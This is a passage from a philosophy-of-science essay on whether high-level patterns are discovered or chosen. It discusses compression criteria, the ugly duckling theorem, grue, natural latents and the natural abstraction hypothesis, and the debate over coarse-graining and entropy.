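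Suñé and Martínez give a counterexample to this last condition. They imagine a data set made of two copies of the same random 600-megabyte string. The first third of that string is a real pattern in the data, because it occurs twice. Now add 200 megabytes of irrelevant noise to that third. The result is half noise, but it still carries information about the data, and nothing shorter than 600 megabytes can reproduce the whole data set, so no shorter pattern disqualifies it. They propose excluding a pattern whenever a simpler one contains all of its information about the data. This excludes the padded string but still counts both gamblers' patterns as real, because Brown's contains information that Jones's lacks, and Jones's is simpler.

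Ladyman and Ross compared descriptions by "logical depth", the number of steps a computer needs to produce something from its shortest program. Suñé and Martínez consider this an unusual choice and use program length instead. But the Game of Life gives us a reason to keep some measure of steps, because describing it in terms of gliders reduces the number of steps without shortening the program.

Because the definition specifies a "physically possible device", it depends on neither what human beings can calculate nor what a supernatural demon could. Ladyman brings in an observer's perspective because anyone who uses a theory is part of the universe and cannot include a complete description of themselves in their model. The definition therefore replaces the limits of human minds with limits that physics imposes on every observer. If a regularity counts as real only because of those limits,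 it still depends on finitude, but of a kind we would share with any other intelligent being.

### Equations and objects

Wallace accepts Dennett's approach but doubts that any definition of "real" can settle which patterns are real. A scientist who uses a pattern and calls it real behaves exactly like one who uses it without calling it real. It is also hard to see how anyone could decide between two slightly different definitions.

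Wallace's solution is to separate two claims about a box of fluid. Physicists can derive the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, from the equations for atoms and some assumptions about the starting state. In the clearest derivations he knows, the fluid corresponds to the longest waves in how the particles are spread through the box. These waves are approximately autonomous, with equations of their own. Wallace calls this "simply a piece of mathematics", with nothing pragmatic about it.

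Describing the result in terms of objects is a further step. One physicist may say that each point of the fluid has a density, and that adding up the density over a region gives its mass. Another may say that regions have masses, and that density is only the ratio of mass to volume as the region shrinks. The equations are the same either way, and fluid dynamicists choose whichever description is clearer without asking which is true. So the statement that there is a fluid in the box rests partly on mathematics and partly on convenience in ordinary language.

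I think the mathematical half of this is a stronger reason than compression alone to believe that high-level regularities are discovered, because it provides what the table of pressures lacked.

Long waves are a better choice than most other averages because they have equations of their own. But this argument doesn't show that long waves are the only quantities in the box with such equations. It also depends on a derivation, and Wallace notes that theories outside physics are rarely mathematical enough to allow one. For example, nobody has derived Gresham's law from physics.

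### Whether every pattern is real

In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, a chapter in a volume on Dennett's paper, McAllister (2026) argues that the whole search for a criterion is a mistake. Dennett planned to answer each chapter but died before he could, as co-editor Tyler Millhouse explains in the University of Arizona College of Information Science's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026).

McAllister starts from the fact that any pattern can be subtracted from any data set of the same length, so the data are always the sum of that pattern and a remainder. Scientists routinely split the same data in several ways, and those studying one pattern treat the others as noise. The surface of the sea, for example, is about twenty kilometres further from the Earth's centre at the equator than at the poles, which oceanographers attribute to the Earth's rotation. It is also some 150 metres higher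 around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because of unevenness in the Earth's gravity, and about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end because of factors such as currents and salinity.

McAllister argues that no objective test separates patterns that correspond to something in the world from bogus ones. He reasons that the world causes all the data, so it must cause every component of the data, and he concludes that all patterns are real.

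He argues against compression on the grounds that it can favour a bogus pattern and miss a genuine one. Suppose that some structure in the world causes the bar code in a frame, and that nothing causes a rival pattern of stripes seven dots wide. At first, the bar code gives the shortest description. Then the other causes at work change, so that the noise flips exactly the dots where the two patterns disagree. The frame now shows perfect seven-dot stripes, and these give the shortest description even though the structure behind the bar code is still operating.

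This "noise" would have to flip about half the dots in the frame, in a precise and regular arrangement. Whatever did that would be a cause of the stripes, so they would no longer be bogus. If the noise were random, a rival pattern chosen beforehand would have less than one chance in a million of giving a description more than 20 bits shorter than the true one. McAllister has therefore shown that one cause can hide another, leaving no usable trace of a real structure in a particular data set, but not that compression picks out patterns that nothing caused. Dennett's criterion is about which patterns exist in some data, and the altered frame doesn't contain the bar code.

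The arithmetic does not make every pattern real by Dennett's standard either. If we subtract a random pattern of 900 dots from a frame, stating the pattern takes about 900 bits and the remainder usually takes about 900 more, which is twice the length of the bit map. A simple pattern unrelated to the frame adds less length but still saves nothing, because the remainder is as long as the original data. McAllister says that the remainder is typically about as complex as the data, because subtracting something regular from something irregular leaves something irregular. That is true, but an irregular remainder can still be short, like the 73 bits of exceptions in a frame with 1% noise. Suñé and Martínez note that ordinary software compresses photographs and sound recordings without loss, which is hard to reconcile with McAllister's earlier claim that empirical data are incompressible.

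The inference from the whole to its components fails too. The sea-surface data could be split into a pattern in which the water spells out somebody's name in letters a hundred kilometres high, and a remainder that cancels the letters exactly. The two add up to the real measurements, as McAllister requires, but it doesn't follow that anything in the ocean produced the letters.

Projectibility gives Dennett a non-arbitrary cut-off between real and unreal patterns, which is the level at which a pattern predicts new data no better than chance. McAllister thinks any cut-off would be arbitrary, and that if a pattern fits one data set with 10% noise and the next with 30%, we have only learned something about its noise level. But a pattern copied dot for dot from a random frame fits that frame perfectly and then gets only about 450 of the next 900 dots right. A bar code pattern with 25% noise gets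 about 675 right, which is fifteen standard deviations better than guessing.

McAllister also asks us to imagine a final data set containing every observation that science ever makes. No new data remain to be predicted, and the order in which people made the observations is irrelevant, but parts of the data set can still resemble one another. A pattern that carries over from one part to another has to be stated only once, so it shortens the description of the whole. For a complete record, then, projectibility becomes a form of compression, and it still distinguishes bar code from a copied frame.

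In *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, Andersen gives up the compression criterion more willingly. Andersen treats compressibility as a useful sign of a pattern, but counts anything with conditions for identifying it and a tolerance for error as a pattern. Every third car to pass an intersection qualifies. Critics think such examples refute the definition. Andersen replies that the definition isn't meant to pick out the good patterns, which is a job for scientific practice. This is consistent, but the definition then can't help decide whether any patterns are privileged in the world itself.

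McAllister's historical evidence is better than his general argument. Astronomers studying photographed spectra of stars used to disregard the absorption lines caused by ozone in the Earth's atmosphere, because they were interested in the stars. In 2005, Elizabeth Griffin reanalysed old spectra to find out how ozone levels varied during the twentieth century. But ozone lines recur at the same wavelengths across spectra, so they pass the tests that an arbitrary remainder fails. The case supports the selection answer, but gives no reason to think that every pattern is real.

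## What theorems say about shared categories

Dennett's criterion compares descriptions of a given record in a given language. It does not explain why anyone should record those quantities or use that language. Several well-known arguments seem to show that every way of grouping things is as good as every other. If that were true, two observers could share their categories only by luck or because they had similar brains. A more recent theorem gives conditions under which two observers must have a category in common.

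### The ugly duckling theorem

In the 1960s the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that any two different things have exactly as many properties in common as any other two, if every possible grouping counts as a property. He called this the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it implies that an ugly duckling resembles a swan as closely as one swan resembles another.

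The proof counts the classes that two objects share. There are 2^n possible classes of n distinct objects, because each object is either in a class or out of it. A class that contains two particular objects can include or exclude each of the remaining n − 2, so any two objects share 2^(n−2) classes. With two swans and a duckling, there are eight classes. The swans share two of them, the class of both swans and the class of all three birds. Each swan also shares two classes with the duckling.

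*Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (Blumson 2022) gives a version for predicates instead of classes. A die can land in six ways, and every predicate about the result is equivalent to some of these six joined by "or". "Lands on an even number", for example, means "lands two, four or six". That makes 2^6 = 64 predicates. Any two dice that land differently share 16 predicates, and each satisfies 16 that the other does not. Their resemblance, measured as the number of predicates they share divided by the number that at least one of them satisfies, is always 16/48, or one third. Blumson points out that the problem therefore arises even with a finite number of properties, though many philosophers have blamed it on things having infinitely many.

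The same arithmetic applies to learning. Suppose an unknown class is equally likely to be any of the 2^n. Once you learn that it contains the first swan, 2^(n−1) candidates remain. Exactly half of them contain the second swan, and the same is true of the duckling. An observer who gave every class equal weight could therefore learn nothing about new cases from old ones, even with unlimited memory and computing power. Every learner has to favour some categories over others, so the fact that people do is not a sign that their minds are small.

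One could escape the theorem by denying that most predicates correspond to genuine properties. The philosopher David Armstrong accepted properties formed with "and" but rejected those formed with "or" or "not". Following John Bacon, Blumson shows that this rule is far too strict. "Red" is equivalent to "red, or both red and square". If "red" and "red and square" were both genuine properties, "red" would be a disjunction of two genuine properties, which the rule forbids. So nothing can have more than one genuine property, and two different things never have any in common. This is also a problem for Fodor and Kim, who both contrasted proper kinds with lists joined by "or". They cannot draw this contrast by logic alone, because any predicate can be rewritten as such a list.

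David Lewis thought that the world itself determines which properties are natural. On his account, a small number, such as the mass and charge of particles, are perfectly natural, and physics discovers them. Other properties are more natural the shorter their definitions in terms of these. Blumson repeats Jonathan Schaffer's objection that ordinary objects do not typically resemble one another in their fundamental physical properties. Swans, for example, are not alike in charge or spin. Lewis's rule about short definitions is meant to deal with such cases, but it would rank money as very unnatural, since any definition of money in terms of particles would be enormous.

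Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and give them different weights. Two swans then resemble each other more than either resembles a duckling, because the properties the swans share have more total weight. Lewis would take the weights to measure how natural a property is. Nelson Goodman, who also discussed the theorem, took them to measure how important a property is to us. Blumson's solution works on either reading, so the theorem does not help to decide between the discovery answer and the selection answer. It only shows that if some categories are privileged in the world itself, it is not because their members have more properties in common.

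### Grue

Goodman had already shown that the same difficulty arises for evidence. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) he invented the word "grue". With a cutoff date of 2100, something is grue if people examine it before then and it is green, or if they do not and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The observations therefore fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses disagree about every emerald first examined after 2100.

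Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. He added the word "bleen", which applies to things examined before 2100 and found to be blue, and to green things not examined by then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would also need a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before 2100, and otherwise bleen".

Goodman preferred "green" to "grue" because "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have often used it in successful predictions. But entrenchment is a fact about how people have used a word, and it is unclear why that should be a guide to the color of emeralds. Lewis could say that green is a more natural property than grue. This would explain why predictions about green things succeed, but it would not help anyone identify which properties are natural, since a speaker who used "grue" could make the same claim for grue.

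### Putnam's mapping argument

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule that takes it from each state to the next. He was attacking functionalism, the view that having a mind means running the right program, whatever the hardware.

Over seven minutes, a rock can be described as doing the same thing as a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. Heat, light and gravity from its surroundings keep changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Call its state in the first minute s1, in the second s2, and so on up to s7. If A is defined as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and B as "s2 or s4 or s6", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the machine does. Different definitions would take it through the states of a computer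 playing any game of chess. If such definitions were enough to make a high-level description true, every high-level description would be true of every object, and the patterns would come entirely from whoever chose the definitions.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did, while the machine's rule also determines what would have happened in other circumstances. If the machine had started in B, it would have gone to A. The list from s1 to s7 doesn't specify what a rock would have done if it had started in a state not on the list. Chalmers therefore required that the mapping support such counterfactuals. The gas law meets this requirement, because for nearly every arrangement of the molecules, the pressure would not have doubled if the engineer had left the volume alone.

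But Chalmers found the requirement too weak. A rock that contains a clock and a dial can satisfy it for any machine that takes no input. The clock keeps the rock's successive states distinct, and each dial position starts a new sequence of states, which can stand for what the machine would have done from a different starting point. He then also required the machine's state to have several components, each corresponding to a separate part of the object. A computer chip satisfies this because every bit of memory has its own location. This reply is much stronger, but it assumes that we know what the object's parts are.

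### Does "short" depend on the language?

Millhouse (2022), in *Really Real Patterns*, proposes a different restriction on mappings. A system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can compute the interpretation, which translates the system's physical states into the terms of the pattern. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be.

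Temperature does well by this standard because the program that averages over the molecules is no longer for 10^24 of them than for a hundred. The rock does badly. If unpredictable inputs drive a machine into one of two equally likely states at each step, a mapping that makes a rock match the machine's history needs about one bit per step. By contrast, a program that reads the voltages in a laptop as zeros and ones stays the same length however long the laptop runs.

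A program could exploit a loophole by telling the time from the rock's weathering and then running a chess program for that many steps. Its length would not grow, but only because it would contain the chess program it was supposed to find in the rock. Chalmers's requirement closes this loophole, since the rock would not respond if the opponent made a different move.

Whether a program counts as short depends partly on the language. The fixed limit on this effect that Suñé and Martínez mention is known as the invariance theorem, and it holds for languages that can express every computation. If K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program for x in language U, and K_V(x) is its length in language V, then

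|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c,

where c depends on the two languages but not on x. The reason is that you can always translate by putting an interpreter for one language in front of a program written in the other, and c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters needed.

This is enough to rule out the rock, because its mapping grows without limit and a change of language can shorten it by only a fixed amount. The theorem is much less useful for a single small case. For one of Dennett's frames of 900 random dots, we can invent a language in which the one-digit program "1" prints exactly that frame, and every other program is an ordinary one with a "0" in front. Every other description is then one bit longer, and a frame with no pattern has the shortest description possible. The invariance theorem allows this because c can easily be over 900 bits. The theorem also doesn't settle which of two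 fairly short interpretations is shorter, so we can't use it to rank one respectable high-level description above another.

Grue falls between these cases. Choosing one second out of a century takes about 32 bits, so a speaker of ordinary English needs about 32 extra bits to state that emeralds are grue, and a speaker whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" needs about as many to state that they are green. Emeralds examined before 2100 fit both hypotheses equally well. If emeralds stay green, however, the first new one examined in 2100 will refute the claim that they are all grue. The grue speaker will then have to add the 32 bits once, and afterwards the two speakers will make the same predictions. So a peculiar language can delay the discovery of a lasting regularity, but not forever. This is little help at any particular time, because there is always another possible language whose speakers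 would make different predictions from ours about some later date.

### Natural latents

A theorem about agreement between observers has to start from something that they already share. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, assume that two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X1 and X2. These might be the molecular states of two well-separated chunks of gas in the same box. Alice and Bob give every combination of observations the same probability, but they explain the observations with different latent variables, that is, variables that they do not observe directly. The theorem concerns two properties that a latent variable can have:

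- **Mediation.** A variable M mediates between X1 and X2 if they are independent given M, so that P(X1, X2 | M) = P(X1 | M) × P(X2 | M). Anyone who knows M learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other.
- **Redundancy.** A variable R is redundant if each part alone determines it, so that R = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2.

The temperature of the gas has both properties to a good approximation. You can estimate it very precisely from either chunk, and once you know it, the exact motions in one chunk don't help you predict those in the other.

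Wentworth and Lorell prove that any redundant variable R is a function of any mediating variable M. They use diagrams, but the exact case for discrete variables takes only a few lines. Given any value of M, X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are too. Let p be the probability that R equals r given that value of M. Since f1(X1) and f2(X2) both equal R, the probability that both equal r is p. Since they are independent, it is also p × p. Therefore p = p², and p must be 0 or 1. This means R has only one possible value for each value of M, so it is a function of M.

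Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that is both mediating and redundant a natural latent. If Alice has one, she knows it is a function of any latent variables Bob uses, as long as his variables account for the whole relation between X1 and X2. If Bob also has a natural latent, each is a function of the other, so they contain the same information under different labels. Alice's guarantee requires that X1 alone and X2 alone each determine her variable, because Bob could use either X1 or X2 as his latent variable, since each trivially mediates between the two.

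Exact redundancy is rare, so the theorem's practical value depends on its approximate version. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes after each run whether heads or tails was more common. The bias mediates exactly between the two runs, because the flips are independent given the bias. The majority result is nearly redundant, because the two runs usually agree on it. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, both runs will contain about 700 heads, give or take 15, and heads will win both times. The runs often disagree only if the coin is almost fair. With a bias of 51%, they disagree about four times in ten.

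On average, someone who has seen one run has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the other, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority result. Direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits. Bob might describe the coin by its shape and weight distribution, without ever thinking about bias. If his description explains why the two runs resemble each other, it must still nearly determine which side wins.

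This result is the strongest mathematical support so far for the idea that differently built observers would have the same categories. It distinguishes temperature from most other averages over the molecules without referring to human senses. But it doesn't guarantee that Bob will ever work out the temperature. He could use a complete list of the molecules in one chunk as his latent variable, which determines the temperature, as the theorem requires, even if he never calculates it. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition, which they don't prove, is that agents with limited bandwidth will tend to use natural latents, because a natural latent contains the least information that can mediate. If they are right, observers use summaries because of their own limits, but which summary they use depends on the structure of the gas.

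Temperature is a natural latent only relative to probabilities that leave the molecular details open. Laplace's demon has no uncertainty about the two chunks, so for the demon they are already independent, and even a variable that never changes mediates between them. Whether temperature is privileged in the world itself therefore depends on whether those probabilities are objective or only express what an observer doesn't know.

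### Systems without a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a natural latent does not always exist. Suppose a mechanism makes two coins match 90% of the time. Only a constant is exactly redundant, because any other function of the first coin will sometimes disagree with any function of the second. But a constant doesn't mediate between the coins, because they are correlated. The first coin could serve as an approximate latent, but someone who saw only the second would have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, eight times the figure for Carol's runs. An exact natural latent exists only when the parts satisfy some exact constraint and are otherwise independent.

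Approximate natural latents are easier to find in systems with a lot of repetition, such as a gas. It is less clear how many exist in economics or psychology, where cases may be as loosely related as the two coins. Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, rely on variety instead of repetition. They prove that a learner can identify hidden concepts, without assuming their type, if the classes of data differ enough from one another.

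The natural latents theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into X1 and X2. The first assumption rules out the problem of grue, because speakers of "green" and "grue" make different predictions about the next century. The second leaves the choice of division open, which restores some of the freedom that Putnam exploited.

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) had already criticised Wentworth's earlier work for depending on how a system is divided into parts. It describes two particles that are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right. If the parts are the two positions, we can tell the side from either one, so this information is redundant. But physicists can describe the same system just as well by its centre of mass and the displacement of one particle from the other. We can then tell the side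 only from the centre of mass, so the information is no longer redundant.

Wentworth replied that because physical influences are local, there is a strongly preferred way to divide the world, which is to split it into small regions of space and time. Recoding what happens inside one region does not change the result. His critics were not convinced, because a centre of mass and a set of distances is a reasonable description of many particles, even though it combines information from distant places. Locality does seem a better basis than human convenience, since any observer in our universe would have to deal with it. It helps less with categories such as money and belief, whose instances do not occupy neat regions. A commenter on an earlier post about natural latents worried that the approach is circular, because it begins with concepts people already have, such as dogs, and works backwards.

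### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorem is part of a larger programme built around Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that low-level systems in our universe have small high-level summaries, and that a wide variety of minds learn to use the same ones. Chan and colleagues thought that the theorems available in 2023 gave this hypothesis little support. None of them implied that different minds would learn the same summaries.

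The earlier results also did not show that natural abstractions form a discrete, countable set. You can work out a gear's rotational speed and its temperature from any patch of the gear, so you can also work out any weighted sum of the two, and there is a continuous range of such sums. The 2025 theorem does not remove this difficulty. It identifies a natural latent only up to relabelling, so it doesn't distinguish an agent who thinks about speed and temperature from one who thinks about their sum and difference.

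Relabelling can also make information useless in practice. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob's variable is a scrambled version of Alice's, each is a function of the other, so the variables are equivalent under the theorem, but Bob would be unable to recover hers. Wentworth accepted this criticism, and also that the early theorems dealt too much with infinite distances. A gear's rotational speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise makes it undetectable from another galaxy. The 2025 error bounds partly address this, since they apply to finite systems.

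Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation describes observations using many latent variables, each contributing to some subset of the observations. It gives conditions under which two such descriptions approximately match. *Research directions in condensation* gives a random walk as an example where the match is not one to one, because each variable in one description corresponds to a few in the other.

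The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* rejects the hypothesis more directly. It argues that minds converge on the same abstractions almost entirely because the minds are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept of blue, and one with plenty of memory may not need abstractions at all. Even two systems with the same senses and memory may form different abstractions because they have different goals.

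The essay illustrates this with a game on a six-by-six board of pixels, which starts in a random arrangement of black and white. A player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. System A scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. System B scores points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the inner four-by-four square. If both have to keep their programs short, A will probably develop the categories "top half" and "bottom half", B will probably develop "rim" and "middle", and neither will have any use for the other's categories.

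A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that it applies to minds with fairly general abilities. Humans cannot see radio waves or infrared light, but both became useful concepts once people had the technology to detect them. The defender agreed that a mind could do without natural abstractions by simulating everything in detail, but it would need enormous computing power or data. On this account, efficient and correct reasoning has to use abstractions from a limited set, though a particular mind may need only some of them. The reply makes the hypothesis more plausible, but it also gives finite minds an essential role, since a mind with unlimited resources has no need to be efficient. No theorem yet shows that efficient and correct reasoning must use abstractions from such a set.

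The game is consistent with the theorem about natural latents. If the starting colours are independent of one another, no pixel carries information about the rest, so there is nothing for Alice and Bob to share. The halves and the rim come entirely from the scoring rules. But if Alice and Bob see only finished boards with perfect scores, and do not know whether A or B was playing, the player's identity is an exact natural latent between the left and right halves of the board. The two winning boards differ in 18 pixels, ten on the upper part of the rim and eight in the lower part of the middle. Any one of these reveals who played, and the player determines the colour of every pixel. Any observer whose latent variables explain the correlation between the left and right halves must have variables that distinguish A's games from B's, even if it has no interest in scoring points.

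## Entropy and the charge that coarse-graining is human-centred

Physicists have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether probabilities like those in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem describe a gas or only what people don't know about it. Most of the disagreement has been about entropy. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system never falls, which is why ice melts in warm water and why no engine can turn all its heat into work. If entropy only measures ignorance, then the second law, one of the best-confirmed regularities in science, is partly about what people don't know.

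### Gibbs's drop of ink

The American physicist J. Willard Gibbs treated the exact state of N molecules as one point in a space with 6N dimensions, called phase space. Since nobody knows which point is the right one, physicists use a probability density ρ that covers many points. By Liouville's theorem, this density moves like an incompressible fluid, which can change its shape but not its volume. Gibbs's formula for entropy,

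S = −k ∫ ρ ln ρ,

depends only on how concentrated the density is, so its value never changes. But when a gas expands into an empty container, its thermodynamic entropy rises.

Gibbs compared the density to a drop of blue ink in a glass of water. The ink draws out into finer and finer threads until the whole glass looks pale blue, but a microscope would still show separate threads, with the same total volume as the original drop. He proposed dividing phase space into small cells and replacing the density in each cell with its average. The entropy of this averaged, or coarse-grained, density can rise even though the entropy of the exact, or fine-grained, density stays constant.

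The baker's transformation, a standard toy model, makes this easy to check. Ink initially covers the left half of a square. Each step stretches the square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle, and stacks the right-hand piece on top of the left-hand one. After one step the ink fills the bottom half. After two steps it forms two horizontal bands, and after three steps four thinner ones, but it always covers half the area. An observer who records only how much ink is on each side finds all of it on the left at first, and equal amounts on both sides from the first step onwards. Averaging over each side then gives an even grey, with an entropy k ln 2 higher than at the start.

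Averaging allows entropy to rise but doesn't guarantee that it will, as te Vrugt (2021) points out in *Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism*. If the observer compares the top half of the square with the bottom half, the same ink starts out evenly divided, is entirely in the bottom half after one step, and is evenly divided again after two. This coarse-grained entropy falls by k ln 2 and then returns to its starting value.

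### The charge

James Clerk Maxwell thought the loss of useful energy depends on who wants to use it. In an 1878 article on diffusion, which Today in Science History quotes, he wrote that the idea of dissipated energy could not occur to a being who could make no use of any energy, or to one who could trace every molecule and seize it at the right moment. It occurs only to "a being in the intermediate stage", who can get hold of some forms of energy but not others.

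The philosopher of physics Michael Redhead called coarse-graining "one of the most deceitful artifices I have ever come across in theoretical physics". Robertson, who quotes this remark, finds two complaints in the literature. One is that the rise in entropy is an illusion, because averaging distorts the true density and the entropy rises only because physicists keep averaging. The other is that the rise is anthropocentric, because people have to choose the size of the cells, which no law of physics fixes. The second complaint is about what Eddington called generic subjectivity, since everyone who chose the same cells would agree about the entropy.

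*Spontaneous irreversibility and objective thermalization in stochastic modifications of quantum theory* (2025) illustrates the second complaint with an extreme case. An agent who treats all of phase space as a single cell may conclude that any system is in equilibrium, because the averaged description never changes.

Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?* (2003), reply that if entropy purely measured ignorance, an ice cube would melt when somebody became sufficiently ignorant of it, which is absurd. This refutes the crudest version of the charge. A more careful critic can say that the molecules behave the same way whatever anyone knows about them, and that human limits only explain why we describe the result as a rise in entropy.

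### Two kinds of argon

Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, defended the careful version with a thought experiment. In it, argon is really a mixture of two gases, A1 and A2, identical except that only A2 dissolves in Whifnium, an undiscovered element. By chance, a box holds half a mole of pure A1 on one side of a partition and half a mole of pure A2 on the other, at the same temperature and pressure. Someone removes the partition and the gases mix.

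Chemists today would say that the entropy has not changed, since two samples of argon have become one larger sample. Every measurement they could make would agree with this. After the discovery of Whifnium, however, chemists would apply the formula for mixing equal amounts of two different gases:

ΔS = nR ln 2,

where n is the total number of moles and R is the gas constant. For one mole this is about 5.76 joules per kelvin. The formula gives the same answer however similar the two gases are, as long as they differ at all.

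The new entropy matters in practice because a change of entropy ΔS at temperature T allows up to TΔS of work to be extracted. At 300 kelvin this is about 1,730 joules, enough to lift a 70-kilogram person two and a half metres. An experimenter can collect this work by replacing the partition with two pistons. One is made of Whifnium, which lets A2 through, so only A1 pushes it. The other is made of a second new element, Whafnium, which lets A1 through, so only A2 pushes it. Each gas expands into the whole box and does half the work, drawing heat from the surroundings, which keeps its temperature constant.

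To an onlooker who has never heard of the two kinds of argon, heat seems to turn entirely into work while the gas ends up as it began, in violation of the second law. Someone who knows that A2 is itself a mixture of two gases could produce the same apparent violation for the chemist with the pistons, and so on without end. Jaynes therefore restated the law to say that nobody can reproducibly lower the entropy by manipulating only the large-scale variables they have chosen to work with. He thought his story only slightly fanciful, because the discovery of isotopes nearly made it true.

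Jaynes concluded that two experimenters can assign different entropies to the same arrangement of molecules without either being wrong. He therefore called entropy "anthropomorphic" and described it as a kind of human information. But in the example, equipment matters more than information. A chemist who knew about the two gases but had no suitable piston would get no work from them, and a piston installed by accident would move whether or not anyone understood why. Jaynes partly concedes this when he says that the greater knowledge corresponds exactly to greater control.

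The argon story is also a case of the better-instruments test. With the new equipment, the claim that mixing leaves the entropy unchanged no longer holds, but the second law still does once the position of the pistons is included among the variables.

Rubino, Brukner and Manzano (2025), in *Coarse-grained quantum thermodynamics*, reach a similar result for the precision of measurements. They model an instrument that cannot distinguish energy levels closer than a fixed amount, so they group nearby levels into blocks and treat each block as a single level. A process that is irreversible at one precision may appear reversible at another, and the work it yields can also differ. The second law still holds at every precision, in the sense that the average work a process requires is at least the change in free energy (the energy available for work at a fixed temperature).

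This result is less surprising than it sounds, because Rubino and colleagues choose the energy of each block so that thermal equilibrium in the detailed description is also thermal equilibrium in the coarse one. For example, a block containing two levels, at energies 0 and kT, has an energy of 0.38kT instead of the simple average, 0.5kT. They argue that the second law requires this choice. Their result therefore shows that coarse observers can all use the same law consistently, but it does not explain why the law is true.

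### Deriving a one-way equation

Robertson answers Redhead's complaint by examining how physicists derive one-way equations from laws that work equally well in both directions of time. The method, which goes back to Robert Zwanzig, applies a projection P to the exact density ρ. The projection keeps some features of the density and discards the rest, which splits ρ into a relevant part, ρ_r = Pρ, and an irrelevant part, ρ_ir = ρ − ρ_r. Gibbs's averaging over cells is one such projection. Another keeps the distribution of positions and velocities for single molecules and discards all correlations between molecules.

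Rearranging the exact law of motion gives an equation for the relevant part:

∂ρ_r(t)/∂t = F ρ_ir(0) + ∫₀ᵗ G(s) ρ_r(t − s) ds.

The molecular laws and the choice of P together determine F and G. Nothing has been lost yet, so the equation is still reversible. But it isn't autonomous, because the future of the relevant part depends on the irrelevant details at the start, through F, and on the whole history since then, through G. Two assumptions remove these dependences:

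- The irrelevant part is zero at the start, so the first term vanishes.
- Memory fades quickly. G(s) falls to almost nothing within a short relaxation time, and ρ_r hardly changes during that time.

The second assumption makes it possible to replace ρ_r(t − s) with ρ_r(t) and to extend the integral to infinity without much error. The result is

∂ρ_r(t)/∂t ≈ D ρ_r(t), where D = ∫₀^∞ G(s) ds.

The right-hand side of the equation contains only the present value of the relevant part, ρ_r. The equation is irreversible, and if P only destroys information, the entropy of ρ_r never falls. Experiments have confirmed versions of the equation that describe radioactive decay and the approach to equilibrium in dilute gases.

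Memory fades in a gas because collisions turn information about single molecules into correlations between pairs, then between larger and larger groups. With many molecules, that information would take an extremely long time to affect the single-molecule distribution again. Collisions are also frequent. In air, a molecule hits another roughly every tenth of a nanosecond, while a scent takes minutes to spread across a room.

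The derivation supports Robertson's point about measurement precision. Physicists don't look up the resolution of their microscopes before choosing P, as they would have to if precision mattered. Matching P to what people can observe doesn't guarantee an autonomous equation either, since some observable quantities have none. Any P gives the exact equation with its memory term, but the two assumptions need not hold for it.

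Redhead also treats the averaged density as a distorted copy of the exact one, like a frictionless plane in a textbook problem. But restoring friction makes the textbook calculation more accurate, whereas restoring ρ_ir just returns us to the equation for every molecule. Robertson therefore classes coarse-graining as omitting details rather than misdescribing them.

### Blurring once or many times

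There are two ways to predict the relevant part of the density at a later time. One is to blur the density, let it evolve for a moment, blur it again, and repeat until that time. The other is to let the exact density evolve for the whole period and blur it once at the end. If both give the same answer, Wallace calls the density forwards-compatible with that coarse-graining.

The ink in the baker's transformation is forwards-compatible with averaging over left and right, because each side has the same amount of ink from the first step onwards, whether or not the ink is blurred at the start. It is not forwards-compatible with averaging over top and bottom. Blurring at the start turns the left-hand block of ink into an even grey that stays even, but without blurring, all the ink is in the bottom half after one step. Someone who compares only top and bottom ignores the fact that the ink started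 on the left, which they need to predict where it will be after that step.

This is Robertson's main answer to the claim that the rise in entropy is an illusion. If a density is forwards-compatible, the exact laws can run undisturbed, and averaging the result once, at any later moment, will show a higher entropy than before. The rise therefore can't be a product of repeated averaging.

Forwards compatibility sometimes fails in the laboratory. In Erwin Hahn's 1950 spin-echo experiment, atomic spins in a magnetic field drift out of step until they appear disordered. A radio pulse then makes them drift back into step, and they emit a signal, the echo. The coarse description had discarded the correlations that produce it. Some critics concluded that coarse-graining in general was unsound. Robertson replies that the method should not be expected to work for the spins, because they are clearly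 not forwards-compatible. Robertson's only explanation for why such cases are exceptional is that "nature is kind".

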